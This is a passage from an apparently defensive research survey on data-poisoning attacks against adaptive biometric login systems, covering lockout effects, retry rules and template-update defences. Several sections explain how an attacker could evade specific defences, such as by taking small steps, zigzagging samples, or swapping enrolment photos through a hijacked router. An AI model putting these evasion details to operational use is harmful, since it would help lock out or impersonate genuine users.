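| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All scores fall by 0.10 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Only genuine scores fall by 0.10 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Only impostor scores rise by 0.10 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

These worked examples use the same bell curves as before. In the last row, the poisoning appears to affect only security while the threshold stays fixed. If an operator noticed the break-ins and raised the threshold to stop them, the system would reject genuine users seven times as often. A backdoor study that reports the FRR only at the old threshold would miss this increase.

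The genuine test samples should come from later sessions than the training samples. Eberz found that many researchers mix all sessions together and pick training samples at random, so the system learns from a user's future behaviour before the test. This lowered the EER by up to 80%, most of all in datasets collected over longer periods. In a poisoning study, it could make both the clean and the poisoned system look more accurate than they would be in use. The clean system must be tested on the same later samples as the poisoned one, because ageing and changing habits also lower scores. If the FRR is 2% on the day of enrolment, and a month later it is 5% on the clean system and 12% on the poisoned one, poisoning accounts for 7 of the 10 additional percentage points.

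If a system updates itself, the tester should also replay the same series of genuine logins twice, once with poisoned samples inserted between the logins and once without. The tester should keep the test samples out of both templates, because a system that learned from them could repair some of the damage during the test.

The uncertainty in the average false rejection rate (FRR) should reflect the number of people tested, not just the number of attempts. In Eberz's eye-movement dataset, two of 30 people had nearly all their attempts rejected. If each person had made 100 attempts, treating the 3,000 attempts as independent would give a 95% interval for the average FRR of about 5.8% to 7.6%. A bootstrap over users, which repeatedly draws 30 people at random with replacement from the original 30 and recalculates the average, would give about 0% to 17%. The wider interval is the right one to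 report because another group of 30 might have contained no such people, or five. To estimate the uncertainty in the effect of poisoning, the tester should resample each person's change in FRR between the clean and poisoned versions, which removes differences between people that existed before the poisoning.

The number of victims matters for the same reason. If none of 30 attacked users is locked out, the attack could still lock out as many as one user in ten, by the rule of 3.

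### What current tests cover

Recent assessment methods may not preserve the detail from such a test. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems* (2025) describes a framework that gives each main area of an identity system a single value. It converts every measurement, including the FRR, to a percentage where 100% is best, and turns yes-or-no answers into 100% or 0%. This gives a quick overview, but if the FRR were one of ten equally weighted measurements, the attack on three users in 1,000 would lower the combined value by less than 0.02 percentage points.

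ISO/IEC's testing standard covers more of what is needed, with clauses on score distributions, error rates at different thresholds, changes over time, the uncertainty of estimates and systems that adapt their stored references. However, its scope excludes error rates "for people deliberately trying to subvert the intended operation" of a system. A poisoning victim is not one of these people, so a tester could reasonably use the standard's methods to measure her FRR, but the attack that comes before the measurement falls outside the standard. ISO/IEC have marked the standard for revision, which would be an opportunity to add the case of a victim whose FRR is measured after an attack.

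The EU's eIDAS regulation allows qualified trust service providers to issue the most trusted kinds of electronic signatures and certificates. These companies have until the end of 2026 to complete biometric tests under rules from the standards body ETSI. The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the performance of the matcher, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). An injection attack feeds false images directly into the software instead of showing them to the camera. It could deliver poisoned samples to a system that updates its templates, but testing whether the system accepts a false image does not show whether it still accepts the owner afterwards.

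None of these three kinds of test specifically addresses tampering with training data, and no standard appears to require testers to check how a poisoned sample, once used in retraining or a template update, affects the genuine user's next login. A laboratory that already collects genuine attempts to test a matcher could add a basic version of this check with little extra work, by submitting a series of poisoned updates and then repeating the same genuine attempts.

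## What do extra false rejections cost the user?

How much a false rejection rate (FRR) affects a user depends on how many tries she gets, how often the system checks her, and what happens when it refuses her. A rejection on the first try delays her by a moment, but one on the last try can send her to a help desk.

### Five tries at a login

If a phone asks for a PIN after five failed tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of reaching the PIN screen is the FRR to the fifth power. For a user with an FRR of 2%, this happens in about one session in 310 million. If poisoning raises her FRR to 60%, it happens in 7.8% of sessions. At 50 sessions a day, she would see the PIN screen about four times a day, and she would make an average of 2.3 tries per session instead of 1.02.

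Real tries aren't independent, because they happen moments apart, in the same light, with the same scarf or wet finger, and the system compares them with the same template. Suppose that for the user with an FRR of 2%, conditions are so bad in one session in 50 that 90% of tries fail, while only 0.2% fail in all other sessions. Her average is still 2%, but all five tries fail in 1.2% of sessions, or about one in 85. If the poisoning victim has an FRR of 90% in half of her sessions and 30% in the other half, her average is still 60%, but all five tries fail in 30% of sessions instead of 7.8%.

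The same holds whenever the FRR varies between sessions. If p is the FRR in a given session, the chance of five failures in a row is the average of p⁵ over all sessions. That average is never below the fifth power of the average p, because sessions with a high p raise it more than sessions with a low p lower it. For a given average FRR, five straight failures are therefore least likely when tries are independent. Poisoning probably makes them more likely, since a drifted template is still there at the next try and on the next day.

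High FRRs also occur without an attack. *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026) tested a system that recognises people by the sound of their blowing at a phone, with ten recordings from each of 50 people. Its FRR was 43.64%, but its accuracy was still 99.09% because fewer than 2% of the comparisons were genuine. Passing the comparisons to a small language model for the final decision cut the FRR to 18.27% or 13.80%, depending on how the researchers presented the data to the model. If five failed tries lock a user out and the tries are independent, cutting the FRR from 43.64% to 13.80% lowers a genuine user's chance of a lockout from 1.6% to 0.005%.

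Users may still lose time when the language model lowers the FRR. Based on running times that Halim and colleagues measured on a laptop, each try takes about 6 seconds without the model and 20 with it, including the five-second recording. Including retries, an average login takes about 10 seconds without the model and 23 with it. Halim and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype is too slow for real use.

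### Interruptions during use

A continuous authentication system that decides every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour, so an FRR of 2% means about 7 interruptions an hour and an FRR of 10% means 36. At 60%, interruptions would come every 17 seconds on average.

Designers therefore rarely let one bad sample lock the device. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz, 2026) tests a system that keeps a running trust score and locks the device when the score drops below 0.5. The score starts at 1. Every second, the system moves it a little towards the similarity between the current face and the enrolled ones, or lowers it if no face is visible. The device locks after 42 seconds with no visible face, or after 38 seconds at a steady similarity of 0.12.

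The researchers tested this on 121 five-minute recordings that 24 people made on their own phones while reading or playing games. The system would have locked out the genuine user in 27 of them, an FRR of 22.3% per recording, not per decision. Over about ten hours of recordings, that is at least 2.7 lockouts an hour. No participant actually lost access, because the researchers analysed the videos afterwards. A main cause of the lockouts was that the face was covered or out of the camera's view. Such failures can last for many seconds, which is too long for the averaging to prevent a lockout.

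A running score offers even less protection against poisoning, which can lower the similarity permanently. Suppose a user's similarity is a steady 0.55. Her trust score falls towards 0.55 and stays there, and the phone never locks. If poisoning lowers the similarity to 0.45, the score crosses 0.5 after 108 seconds. She enters her PIN, the score goes back to 1, and 108 seconds later the phone locks again. (This is a worked example with the settings that Palmetshofer and colleagues used.)

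### How people react to rejection

No user study appears to have exposed people to a poisoned system. Existing studies look at rejection or trouble with biometrics in general, but they are relevant because users normally can't tell why a system rejected them.

The most direct evidence comes from *Usability and Security Perceptions of Implicit Authentication* (Khan, Hengartner and Vogel, 2015). Implicit authentication recognises phone users by their behaviour and asks for a PIN, pattern or password only when the behaviour looks wrong. In the laboratory, 37 Android users did a series of tasks with this method and with their usual lock, and 34 of them then used implicit authentication on their own phones for three days. The recognition was simulated. The software interrupted participants at rates the researchers had chosen from earlier work, while the participants believed it was analysing their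 touch.

Thirty-five percent of participants found the false rejections somewhat or very annoying. Even so, 91% called the method convenient, and about a third wanted it as their main lock. Participants also finished their tasks faster than with their usual lock, without making more errors. People therefore seem to tolerate some false rejections if the system saves them trouble the rest of the time.

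A poisoning victim would probably be less forgiving than Khan and colleagues' participants, who experienced simulated but realistic error rates, not an FRR of 60%, and for only three days. Khan and colleagues also describe an earlier laboratory study by Crawford and Renaud, in which 30 people used a similar simulated system. One of the three groups failed every implicit check, which comes closest to a complete lockout. Of all the participants, 90% said they would consider adopting the method, but Crawford and Renaud did not measure how much the rejections annoyed people.

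In *Do They Understand What They Are Using?* (2024), many participants said they would switch from biometrics to another method if changes in their appearance caused trouble or if somebody attacked them. Others didn't know what to do and suggested leaving the problem to someone else, such as a family member. In practice, people who say they would switch may just keep retrying. *Unlocking with the Heart* (2026), a pilot study of logging in by heartbeat, reports that 52.2% of participants would be comfortable with this and suggests that a fallback may influence how people judge it. However, the study did not match real heartbeats against stored templates, so it can't show how people react when a match fails.

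### Retry limits and required alternatives

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical rules for logging in to federal online services. The current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), limits the number of tries and the role of biometrics.

NIST lets a system allow five consecutive failures, or ten if it has adequate protection against fake traits. If tries are independent, the user with an FRR of 60% would have a 7.8% chance of failing all five and a 0.6% chance of failing all ten. Once the limit is reached, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with the protection, the system must disable the biometric and offer another factor if the user already has one. The delays add up to at least 22.5 minutes, or 45 with the protection, so disabling the owner's biometric through deliberate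 failures takes at least that long.

The rules are stricter about impostors than about genuine users. They require that a system match an impostor's sample no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, but only recommend a false non-match rate (the share of genuine comparisons that fail) below 5%. NIST explain that designers usually favour security because a user can often repeat the measurement or log in another way. Repeating the measurement helps if the face was badly lit, but much less if the template is poisoned.

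Under the same rules, a service can use a biometric only together with a physical device and must always offer a non-biometric option, so a falsely rejected user has another way to authenticate.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login products, sets a compulsory limit on false rejections. Under its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a laboratory must show that a biometric component's false rejection rate is below 7% at the two certification levels that need 25 test subjects, or below 5% at the two that need 245. The upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to meet the limit, so the measured rate must be somewhat below it.

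These percentages refer to transactions, which may each include several attempts. A transaction ends when the system tells the user that it has accepted or rejected her. If a product allows three independent attempts per transaction, it could reject 37% of attempts and still have an FRR of 5%. The 5% in the two documents therefore doesn't describe the same experience. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a product that allows five transactions before it switches to a fallback. Each transaction should last no more than 30 seconds, so a user could spend two and a half minutes failing before she can enter a PIN instead.

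Both sets of rules concern average performance on a clean system, so meeting them says little about a single poisoning victim.

### How a fallback can weaken security

A fallback such as a PIN gives a rejected user another way to authenticate, but an attacker can also target it. *Do They Understand What They Are Using?* reports that surprisingly few participants thought of attacking the fallback, although every modern biometric system has one. Many participants believed that biometrics were more secure than PINs and passwords. According to the study, this can't currently be true in practice, because an attacker can ignore the biometric and attack the PIN instead.

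A PIN can be hard to guess. NIST requires PINs of this kind to have at least four characters, recommends six, and allows no more than ten consecutive wrong entries. Ten guesses succeed 0.1% of the time against a random four-digit PIN and 0.001% of the time against a random six-digit one. By comparison, a random stranger who gets five tries at a biometric with a false match rate of one in 10,000 succeeds about 0.05% of the time. However, many people choose PINs that are easy to guess, and anyone nearby can watch them type.

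If the PIN was always available, poisoning doesn't give the attacker a new way in, but it can make getting in with the PIN easier because the victim has to type it more often. Suppose she unlocks her phone 50 times a day and types the PIN as soon as face recognition fails. If the FRR rises from 2% to 60%, she goes from typing it once a day to 30 times, sometimes on a train or in a café where others could see it. She may also get tired of typing it and choose a shorter PIN or turn the lock off.

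A lockout is more dangerous when it gives attackers a way in that they didn't have before. Adler observes in *Biometric System Security* that attackers who stop people from using a biometric often want to force a switch to something easier to get around, such as a human operator who can override the system. Enough errors can also lead operators to distrust the biometric or abandon it. Help-desk staff who deal with rejected employees all day may well stop checking each caller carefully, and then an attacker only has to phone and claim to be a rejected employee.

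Adler also describes how some systems automatically lower their threshold, and so accept more impostors, if an attacker enrols many noisy samples. An operator could make the same mistake by lowering a victim's threshold to stop her complaints.

Re-enrolment repairs a poisoned template, but not a poisoned impostor pool or shared network. A user who has only the biometric can't prove who she is in order to re-enrol, so she has to go through account recovery. NIST advises services to encourage users to keep at least two separate means of authentication, so that they seldom need recovery.

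Without a fallback, false rejections can lock a user out. An employee at a door with only a fingerprint reader can keep trying if her FRR is 60%, but if it is 100%, she has to wait for somebody to let her in. A fallback she can't use, such as a PIN she can't remember or has trouble typing, leaves her in the same position.

### When should a system demand re-authentication?

An operator who tolerates more odd behaviour interrupts users less but gives attackers more room to act. *Adversarial Attacks on Continuous Authentication Security* (Sarıtaş, Shereen and colleagues, GameSec 2019) models this choice as a game between an operator and an attacker who has taken over an employee's computer.

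The operator moves first, choosing an FRR for continuous authentication and a budget for intrusion detection, which separately looks for the attacker's activity. The attacker knows both choices and, in each time slot, can wait, listen to the employee's traffic to learn how to imitate her, or attack. Listening and attacking both risk detection, which ends the game. If the behaviour in a slot fails the authentication check, the system blocks the account, then unblocks it with probability q in each later slot.

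Sarıtaş and colleagues prove that the attacker's best strategy is to listen until they have gathered a certain amount of information and to attack from then on. With the default settings, the attacker switches after 34 observations. The operator's average reward first rises with the FRR and then falls, because the system accepts too many imitations when the FRR is very low and the employee hardly gets any work done when it is very high. The best FRR depends on how harmful a successful attack is compared with a slot of lost work.

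The model also shows why recovery time matters so much. If the employee is active in every slot and nobody attacks, the system blocks her for a share of the time equal to

FRR / (FRR + q).

The paper's default FRR is 1% and its default q is 0.7, so a block lasts 1.4 slots on average. The table compares this with a slower recovery that takes ten slots on average (q = 0.1). The percentages are calculated from the formula, not measured.

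| FRR per slot | Time blocked, fast recovery | Time blocked, slow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 60% | 46% | 86% |

When recovery from a false rejection is slow, an employee loses half her working time even at an FRR of 10%. Speeding up recovery may therefore help a victim as much as lowering her FRR.

Poisoning would make the operator's calculation unreliable. In the model, the operator raises the FRR by making the check stricter, which also improves detection. An attacker who poisons the data can raise the employee's FRR without improving detection, and an operator who still believes the FRR is 1% has no reason to change the settings. The model also counts the work that the operator loses while the account is blocked, but not the employee's annoyance or the risk that she switches to something less secure.

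### Telling a rejected user from an attacker

Retry limits exist because repeated failures may come from an attacker. If a system could recognise the genuine user's failures, it could give her more tries without giving an attacker more.

In *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks*, Habib, Khan and colleagues (2023) propose a way to do this for one kind of attacker. A statistical attacker uses other people's data to work out which behaviour is common, then submits samples likely to resemble the victim's. Their version of the attack broke into 37% of accounts at the first attempt and 67% by the fifth, averaged over touch, typing, mouse movement, gait and voice.

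When such an attack fails, the attacker usually tries something quite different. A rejected user tends to do much the same thing again. The detector therefore looks at two consecutive samples, x₁ and x₂, and computes

w₁d(x₁, c) + w₂d(x₂, c) + w₃d(x₁, x₂) + w₄(2 − a₁ − a₂).

Here d is a distance, c is the centroid of the user's samples, each a is 1 if the classifier accepted that sample and 0 if it didn't, and the w's are weights. A high total suggests an attack.

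On average, the detector caught 94% of the two most effective attacks and raised a false alarm 3% of the time. Using three samples instead of two raised these rates to 98% and 3.2%. The averages leave out mouse movement, because the new attack usually succeeded there within two attempts and left too little data. Habib and colleagues add that the method doesn't protect people whose behaviour is close to the average, because attackers can often break into their accounts at the first attempt.

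The abstract presents the 3% as the chance of mistaking a false rejection for an attack, but the researchers measured it on users' samples in general, most of which the classifier would have accepted, because consecutive false rejections were rare in the voice, typing and gait data. They also set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of each user's own totals, which makes a false alarm rate of about 3% almost inevitable. The rate is probably higher among rejected samples, since each rejection adds to the total. If a system ran the detector every 10 seconds, a 3% rate would mean about 11 false alarms an hour, more than the 7 interruptions from an FRR of 2%.

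A poisoning victim could fare even worse. If her template has drifted, her samples lie far from the stored centroid and the classifier rejects them, which raises three of the four terms. The fourth, the distance between her two samples, stays small. Depending on the weights, the detector might treat her as an attacker and deny her the extra tries it was meant to provide. If the centroid c came from a clean copy of her enrolment data instead, her samples would lie close to it and the total would be lower. Habib and colleagues tested neither case.

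## Can template updates be screened without blocking genuine change?

A man who grows a beard over a month looks steadily less like the face in his stored template. An attacker who is dragging the template towards another face also submits samples that look steadily less like the stored one. A system that doesn't update templates from unusual samples will stop the attacker, but it will also keep comparing the bearded man with a clean-shaven template, so his scores will stay low for as long as he keeps the beard.

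*Adaptive Biometric Systems*, a review of the field, explains that recognition tends to get worse over time if templates are never updated. But updates can also add impostors' data to the templates, as Orrù warns in a doctoral thesis on face recognition. Several defences therefore try to separate good updates from bad ones. Their designers mostly wanted to stop break-ins, and no study up to 2026 appears to have tested any of them against an attacker who only wants to lock the user out.

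### A stricter update threshold

The simplest defence is to raise the update threshold so that the system learns only from samples very close to the template. The earlier example used an average of ten images, an acceptance radius of 1 and an update radius of 0.8. Each poisoned update moved the centroid by up to 0.08, and the system rejected the owner's typical sample after 13 of them. Halving the update radius to 0.4 halves the step, so the attacker needs 26 updates.

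The same step limits how fast the system can follow its owner. Suppose her appearance changes steadily by v between logins. With a finite window of n samples, the centroid trails her by a gap that settles at nv. If that gap is larger than the update radius d, her samples no longer qualify and the template stops moving. The system can therefore follow a steady change of at most d/n per login, which is also the fastest drift an attacker can cause. Reducing d to slow the attacker lowers the owner's limit by the same factor.

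A strict limit on template updates can block genuine ones because samples vary from one login to the next with lighting, pose and expression, and this variation can use up the whole update radius. Slow change alone would matter little. A beard that moves its owner's samples by 0.6 over 150 logins moves them by 0.004 each time, far below the limit of 0.04 that comes with the smaller radius. The strict thresholds that Biggio and colleagues used for faces and Giot and colleagues tried on typing blocked most genuine updates.

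Screening can also block sudden genuine changes. If new glasses move the owner's samples by 0.5 overnight, a system with an update radius of 0.8 adapts to the change, while one with a radius of 0.4 does not. With the smaller radius, she can still log in, but her typical margin drops from 0.5 to about 0.17 and stays there.

### Undoing runs of updates

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, proposed a defence that checks how far the template has moved over several updates. Russu (2017), a co-author, explains in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* that the system stores its last k centroids and centres a "sanitisation" sphere of radius r on the oldest. After each update, the system checks whether the new centroid lies inside the sphere. If it does, the sphere moves to the next centroid in the sequence. Otherwise, the system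 discards the last k updates, restores the old centroid and can alert an administrator.

The reasoning is that poisoned updates all move the centroid in the same direction, while genuine ones vary in direction and largely cancel out. An attacker who moves the centroid as fast as possible shifts it by kd/n in k updates, so the sphere can catch an attack only if r is smaller than kd/n.

Russu tested the sphere on one attacker and one victim, whose template was an average of five images. The system detected the attack after four poisoned updates and restored an earlier centroid, and the victim's acceptance rate recovered. But the test sequence included only three genuine attempts and two impostor attempts before the attack began. The test shows that the sphere can stop a fast attack, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the sphere would undo a genuine user's updates over a year.

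Russu concedes that an attacker can evade the sphere by taking smaller steps, but argues that this would take significantly more of them. How many more depends on the settings. Suppose the system in the worked example uses k = 5 and r = 0.3. If the attacker places each sample 0.8 from the centroid, the centroid is 0.32 away after four poisoned updates, and the system undoes them. An attacker who knows the settings can place each sample 0.6 from the centroid. The centroid then moves 0.06 per update, never leaves the sphere, and passes the point of lockout after 17 updates instead of 13. With r = 0.1, the attacker would need 51 updates.

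A smaller sphere also undoes more genuine change. If the man with the beard shaves it off and his samples shift by 0.8 in a day, the centroid moves 0.33 toward them over five updates. With r = 0.3, the system then restores the bearded template, and the same thing happens over his next five logins. His typical face still passes with a margin of 0.056, but the template never fully adapts to his new appearance, and the system rejects any sample that falls a little further out.

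Lovisotto and colleagues raise a similar objection. They show that images of a person with facial hair can cluster away from the rest of that person's template, and conclude that the sphere would block such updates. This is right for abrupt changes but too pessimistic for gradual ones, because the sphere moves with the template and only limits how fast the template can move.

### Checking that known samples still pass

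A different approach is to watch for false rejections themselves. It comes from the anomaly detection research on which Biggio and colleagues based their attack. That research was first published as *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), and Kloft and Laskov extended it in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). They studied software that protects a web server by averaging normal requests into a centroid and raising an alarm when a new request lies too far from it. The software updates the centroid as traffic changes. A false alarm about a normal request corresponds to the false rejection of a genuine user.

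The defence Kloft and Laskov describe needs a set of normal samples that the system never learns from. Each time the centroid moves, the system checks what share of these samples it would now reject. Updates continue while the share stays below a limit α. If it rises above α, the system returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating.

They prove a bound on what an attacker can achieve under this rule. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the incoming samples, the expected drift, measured in acceptance radii, is at most

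[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)],

however long the attack lasts. With α = 0.5%, an attacker who supplies a fifth of the samples can move the centroid by about a quarter of the radius. An attacker who supplies half can move it by about one radius, which is where the owner's typical sample starts to fail. (The proof assumes that the system uses one radius for accepting samples and for learning from them.)

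In a simulation on real web traffic, an attack succeeded when it supplied 16% of the requests and failed when it supplied 14%, close to the 15.2% threshold that the theory predicted. A busy website constantly receives normal requests that dilute the poison, but a phone receives no genuine logins while its owner is in hospital. The attacker's share of the samples, ν, then approaches 1, and the bound no longer limits the attack. The check on known samples would still work, because it doesn't depend on the owner logging in.

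According to Kloft and Laskov, a limit that is too low causes a "quasi-permanent shutdown" of updates, while one that is too high lets an attack go unnoticed. They chose 0.5%, using 500 held-out requests. A person who enrols a face or a finger might be able to spare 20 samples, which would measure the false rejection rate (FRR) only in steps of 5%. A cruder rule could still be useful, such as stopping updates when the system rejects at least three of the 20. If each sample fails independently, a clean template with an FRR of 2% has a 0.7% chance of triggering this rule, while a poisoned one with an FRR of 20% has a 79% chance.

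Lovisotto and colleagues raise two objections to using this defence in biometrics. First, their own attack barely increases false rejections, so there would be nothing to detect. This is a serious problem when the attacker's goal is impersonation, but it matters little for lockout, because a lockout attack has to make genuine samples fail. Second, a biometric system has no held-out samples of its user. An operator could set some aside at enrolment, which would make the template smaller. However, images taken within the same minute will vary less than the user's later logins, and may keep passing after those logins have begun to fail.

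Held-out samples also go out of date. If the owner's appearance changes by more than the acceptance radius over several years and the template follows her correctly, the system will reject every sample from her enrolment. The rule would then switch off updates even though they were correct. Kloft and Laskov's simulation did not have this problem because they drew the held-out requests from the same pool as the rest. A biometric system would need to replace its held-out samples periodically with new ones that certainly came from the owner, which means checking her identity in some other way.

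### Comparing the directions of updates

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a detector of their own. It ignores how far an update moves the template and looks only at where it points. For two consecutive updates x₁ and x₂ and the current centroid c, the detector computes the differences Δ₁ = c − x₁ and Δ₂ = c − x₂ and then the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖).

The cosine is 1 if both samples lie in the same direction from the centroid, 0 if their directions are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In two dimensions, for example, samples that differ from the centroid by (0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.98. If the second difference is (−0.1, 0.5) instead, the cosine is −0.03. Poisoned samples all move towards the attacker's face, so their cosines should be high. If a cosine exceeds a set threshold, the system treats the updates as poisoned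 and removes them.

This is the only one of these defences that its designers tested on a large number of genuine changes. They used automatic tools to label the victims' photographs for four causes of variation, then grouped the photographs into sequences. Those in a given sequence were all taken within the same three years of the person's age, all showed glasses or sunglasses, all showed facial hair, or all showed the head turned by a similar amount. The order within each sequence was random. This produced 1,132,994 legitimate updates to compare with the poisoned ones. There must be many fewer distinct photographs, because the 1,000 attacker-victim pairs shared 200 victims.

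The table lists the detector's equal error rate (EER), which is its error rate at the threshold where the share of legitimate updates it flags equals the share of poisoned updates it misses. The last column shows the share of legitimate updates it apparently flagged on ResNet-50 with a threshold set on VGG16.

| Cause of change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | VGG16 threshold on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
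| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% | 27.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 12.6% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 11.1% |
| All | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% | 13.9% |

Glasses, and sunglasses in particular, were about twice as likely to cause a false alarm as anything else. Lovisotto and colleagues think this is because sunglasses are rare in the networks' training data. The networks learned to ignore age and pose but not sunglasses, so sunglasses shift every image in much the same direction.

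A threshold set on FaceNet worked almost equally well on ResNet-50, and vice versa. VGG16 was the exception. Lovisotto and colleagues describe its error rate after transfer as "slightly higher", but that understates the problem, because the detector flagged more than a quarter of the updates with glasses. An operator who changes the network should plan to set the threshold again.

The detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's own images. This is a little better than expected from its EER of 7.7%. Two injections make one pair, and at that EER the detector should catch about 92% of pairs. With two pairs, it should catch 99.4% of attacks, so either the count includes one more sample than it seems to, or the first pair of an attack is easier to catch than later ones.

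The attackers in this test didn't know about the detector and submitted their samples consecutively. Because the detector compares only consecutive updates, an attacker could try to evade it by waiting for the owner to log in after every poisoned sample. Each pair would then contain one poisoned and one genuine update, with largely unrelated directions. In the earlier worked example, though, one genuine login after every poisoned update was enough to keep the owner's typical sample acceptable, so this tactic may help an impersonator more than someone trying to lock the owner out.

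An attacker with precise control over the samples could also zigzag, placing them alternately 45 degrees to the left and right of the intended direction. Consecutive updates would then be at right angles, with a cosine of about 0, and the sideways movements would cancel. In the worked example, the forward movement per update drops from 0.08 to 0.057, so the lockout takes about 18 updates instead of 13. Somebody wearing printed glasses would struggle to be that precise, but a program that submits altered samples directly, as in the fingerprint attack by Xue and colleagues, might manage it. Comparing each update with several earlier ones instead of just the last would make both tricks harder, but would probably cause more false alarms.

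The test also didn't include a pure denial attack, in which the attacker only wants to lock the owner out. That attacker can shift the template in any direction, including the one in which sunglasses shift the owner's samples. The attack would then look like the kind of genuine change that the detector handles worst.

### What false alarms cost

If a user's phone updates its template five times a day and the detector flags 7.7% of legitimate updates, as it did overall on FaceNet, it will discard about 2.7 genuine updates a week. The number is closer to 5 if she wears glasses, and more than 9 at the 27% rate.

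The detector flags samples that differ from the template in a consistent way. A user's samples also differ in this way when her appearance has really changed, so the updates she loses, one in 13, are likely to be the ones she needs most. Losing the same share at random would hardly matter, because the rest would keep the template current.

Nearly all the alarms will also be false. If one update in 10,000 is malicious, then 10,000 updates produce about 770 false alarms and 0.92 real ones on average, so only about 0.1% of alarms are real. A company with 1,000 employees would get about 385 alarms a day, far too many to investigate, and only about one every two days would be real.

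An operator can choose a stricter alarm threshold that flags only 1% of legitimate pairs. If the cosines of legitimate and poisoned pairs follow bell curves of equal width, this threshold would still catch about 70% of poisoned pairs. That may be enough, because a lockout takes many updates. If detections are independent, the alarm would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of three poisoned updates, and the user would lose only one genuine update roughly every three weeks.

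An alarm should never cause the system to reject the login. If it did, a user with an FRR of 2% would fail about 9.5% of the time at the 7.7% setting, and the defence would cause the false rejections it was meant to prevent. The sample has already passed the acceptance threshold, so the system can let the user in and put the update in quarantine, a separate store that has no influence on the template. A false alarm then delays the template's adaptation, and the system can still use the sample later.

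### Confirming updates with a PIN

All of these defences use a sample's position as evidence of whether it came from the owner. A PIN provides separate evidence. Lovisotto and colleagues, citing Microsoft's documentation from 2017, report that Windows Hello prompted users to enter their PIN or password again before it updated a template. This works well for changes such as a beard or new glasses, because the owner can confirm a large change as easily as a small one.

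Asking for a PIN at every update would mean 35 requests a week in the example above, which would defeat much of the purpose of face login. Asking only about quarantined updates would reduce that to 2.7 a week, which the system could combine into one request.

A correct PIN shows that somebody who knows it is present now, but not whose face the camera recorded a minute ago. Suppose a colleague tries to unlock the owner's phone and fails, and the owner then takes it back and types her PIN. A system that accepts earlier samples after any correct PIN might add the colleague's face to her template. It would be safer to take a new image while she types and release the quarantined samples only if they resemble it. An attacker could still corrupt the template, but would have to be in front of the camera while the PIN is being typed.

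The protection also ends if the attacker learns the PIN. Such an attacker can already log in, but confirming a template update with the PIN would let them keep access after the owner changes it, or make the system reject the owner's face.

### Keeping old samples and restoring old templates

Giving the enrolment samples a permanent share of the template can limit drift without requiring the system to judge individual updates. Suppose that in the worked example half the weight always stays with the enrolment average and the other half follows recent updates. However many samples an attacker submits, the centroid can't move more than 0.8 from its original position, because the samples needed to pull it further would no longer qualify. The owner's typical sample still passes, but by only 0.056.

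The permanent share also limits how far the template can follow genuine change. If the owner's appearance changes slowly, the centroid moves only half as far as she does. The system stops updating the template once she has moved 1.6 from her enrolment position, and it rejects her typical sample at 1.8, compared with 1 if there were no updates. She therefore gets most of the benefit of adapting for some years, then has to enrol again. This is reasonable for an adult's face but works poorly for a child's face or for typing, which change faster.

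Rollback reverses poisoning that has already changed the template. The system keeps dated copies of the template and restores one from before the attack. The copies need little storage, since a year of weekly centroids at 512 bytes per embedding takes up about 27 kilobytes. However, each copy is sensitive biometric data and needs the same protection as the current template.

The hard part is deciding how far back to restore the template. The sanitisation sphere restores the centroid from k updates ago, which works if the attack started within those k updates. If an attacker has moved the template slowly for a month and then tries to move it faster, the restored centroid will already be poisoned. Going back to enrolment removes all the poison from updates, but also everything the system has since learned about the owner. The system could then reject a man who enrolled clean-shaven and now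 has a beard.

A genuine user could confirm his identity with a PIN and give the system a few new images. The system can then restore the enrolment template and add back only the later updates that resemble those images. If the user can't confirm his identity, quarantining the disputed updates is safer than deleting them. An attacker who can trigger deletions could stop the template from ever adapting, so that the system eventually rejects the user as he ages.

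## Can poisoned enrolment and training data be removed without rejecting genuine users?

The defences for template updates compare new samples with an existing template. At enrolment there is no template yet, so the system has nothing to check a new user's ten photos against. If an attacker replaces some of them with photos of their own face, the first template will be built from both people.

Four studies published between 2021 and 2025 tested detectors for data poisoning in face and voice systems. They report how many attacks the detectors caught, and they give or imply a false alarm rate. None measured how often genuine users could log in once the poisoned files were gone, so none has shown that its detector helps a user who keeps getting rejected.

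### Two people in one account

Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, consider a website where people sign up with ten photos of their face. The attacker has broken into the victim's home router and intercepts the photos on their way to the site, replacing some with ordinary photos of the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the site's software.

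The researchers tested the attack on a pretrained FaceNet network followed by a support vector machine (SVM). One dataset contained photos of 200 people, mostly against white backgrounds, and the other contained photos of 158 celebrities in varied settings. When the attacker replaced five of the ten photos, the system recognised both the victim and the attacker more than 90% of the time. Attackers who resembled their victims were not noticeably more successful than attackers chosen at random. In a small test of BioID, a commercial app, a woman enrolled her face and a man then enrolled his in the same account, after which both could log in.

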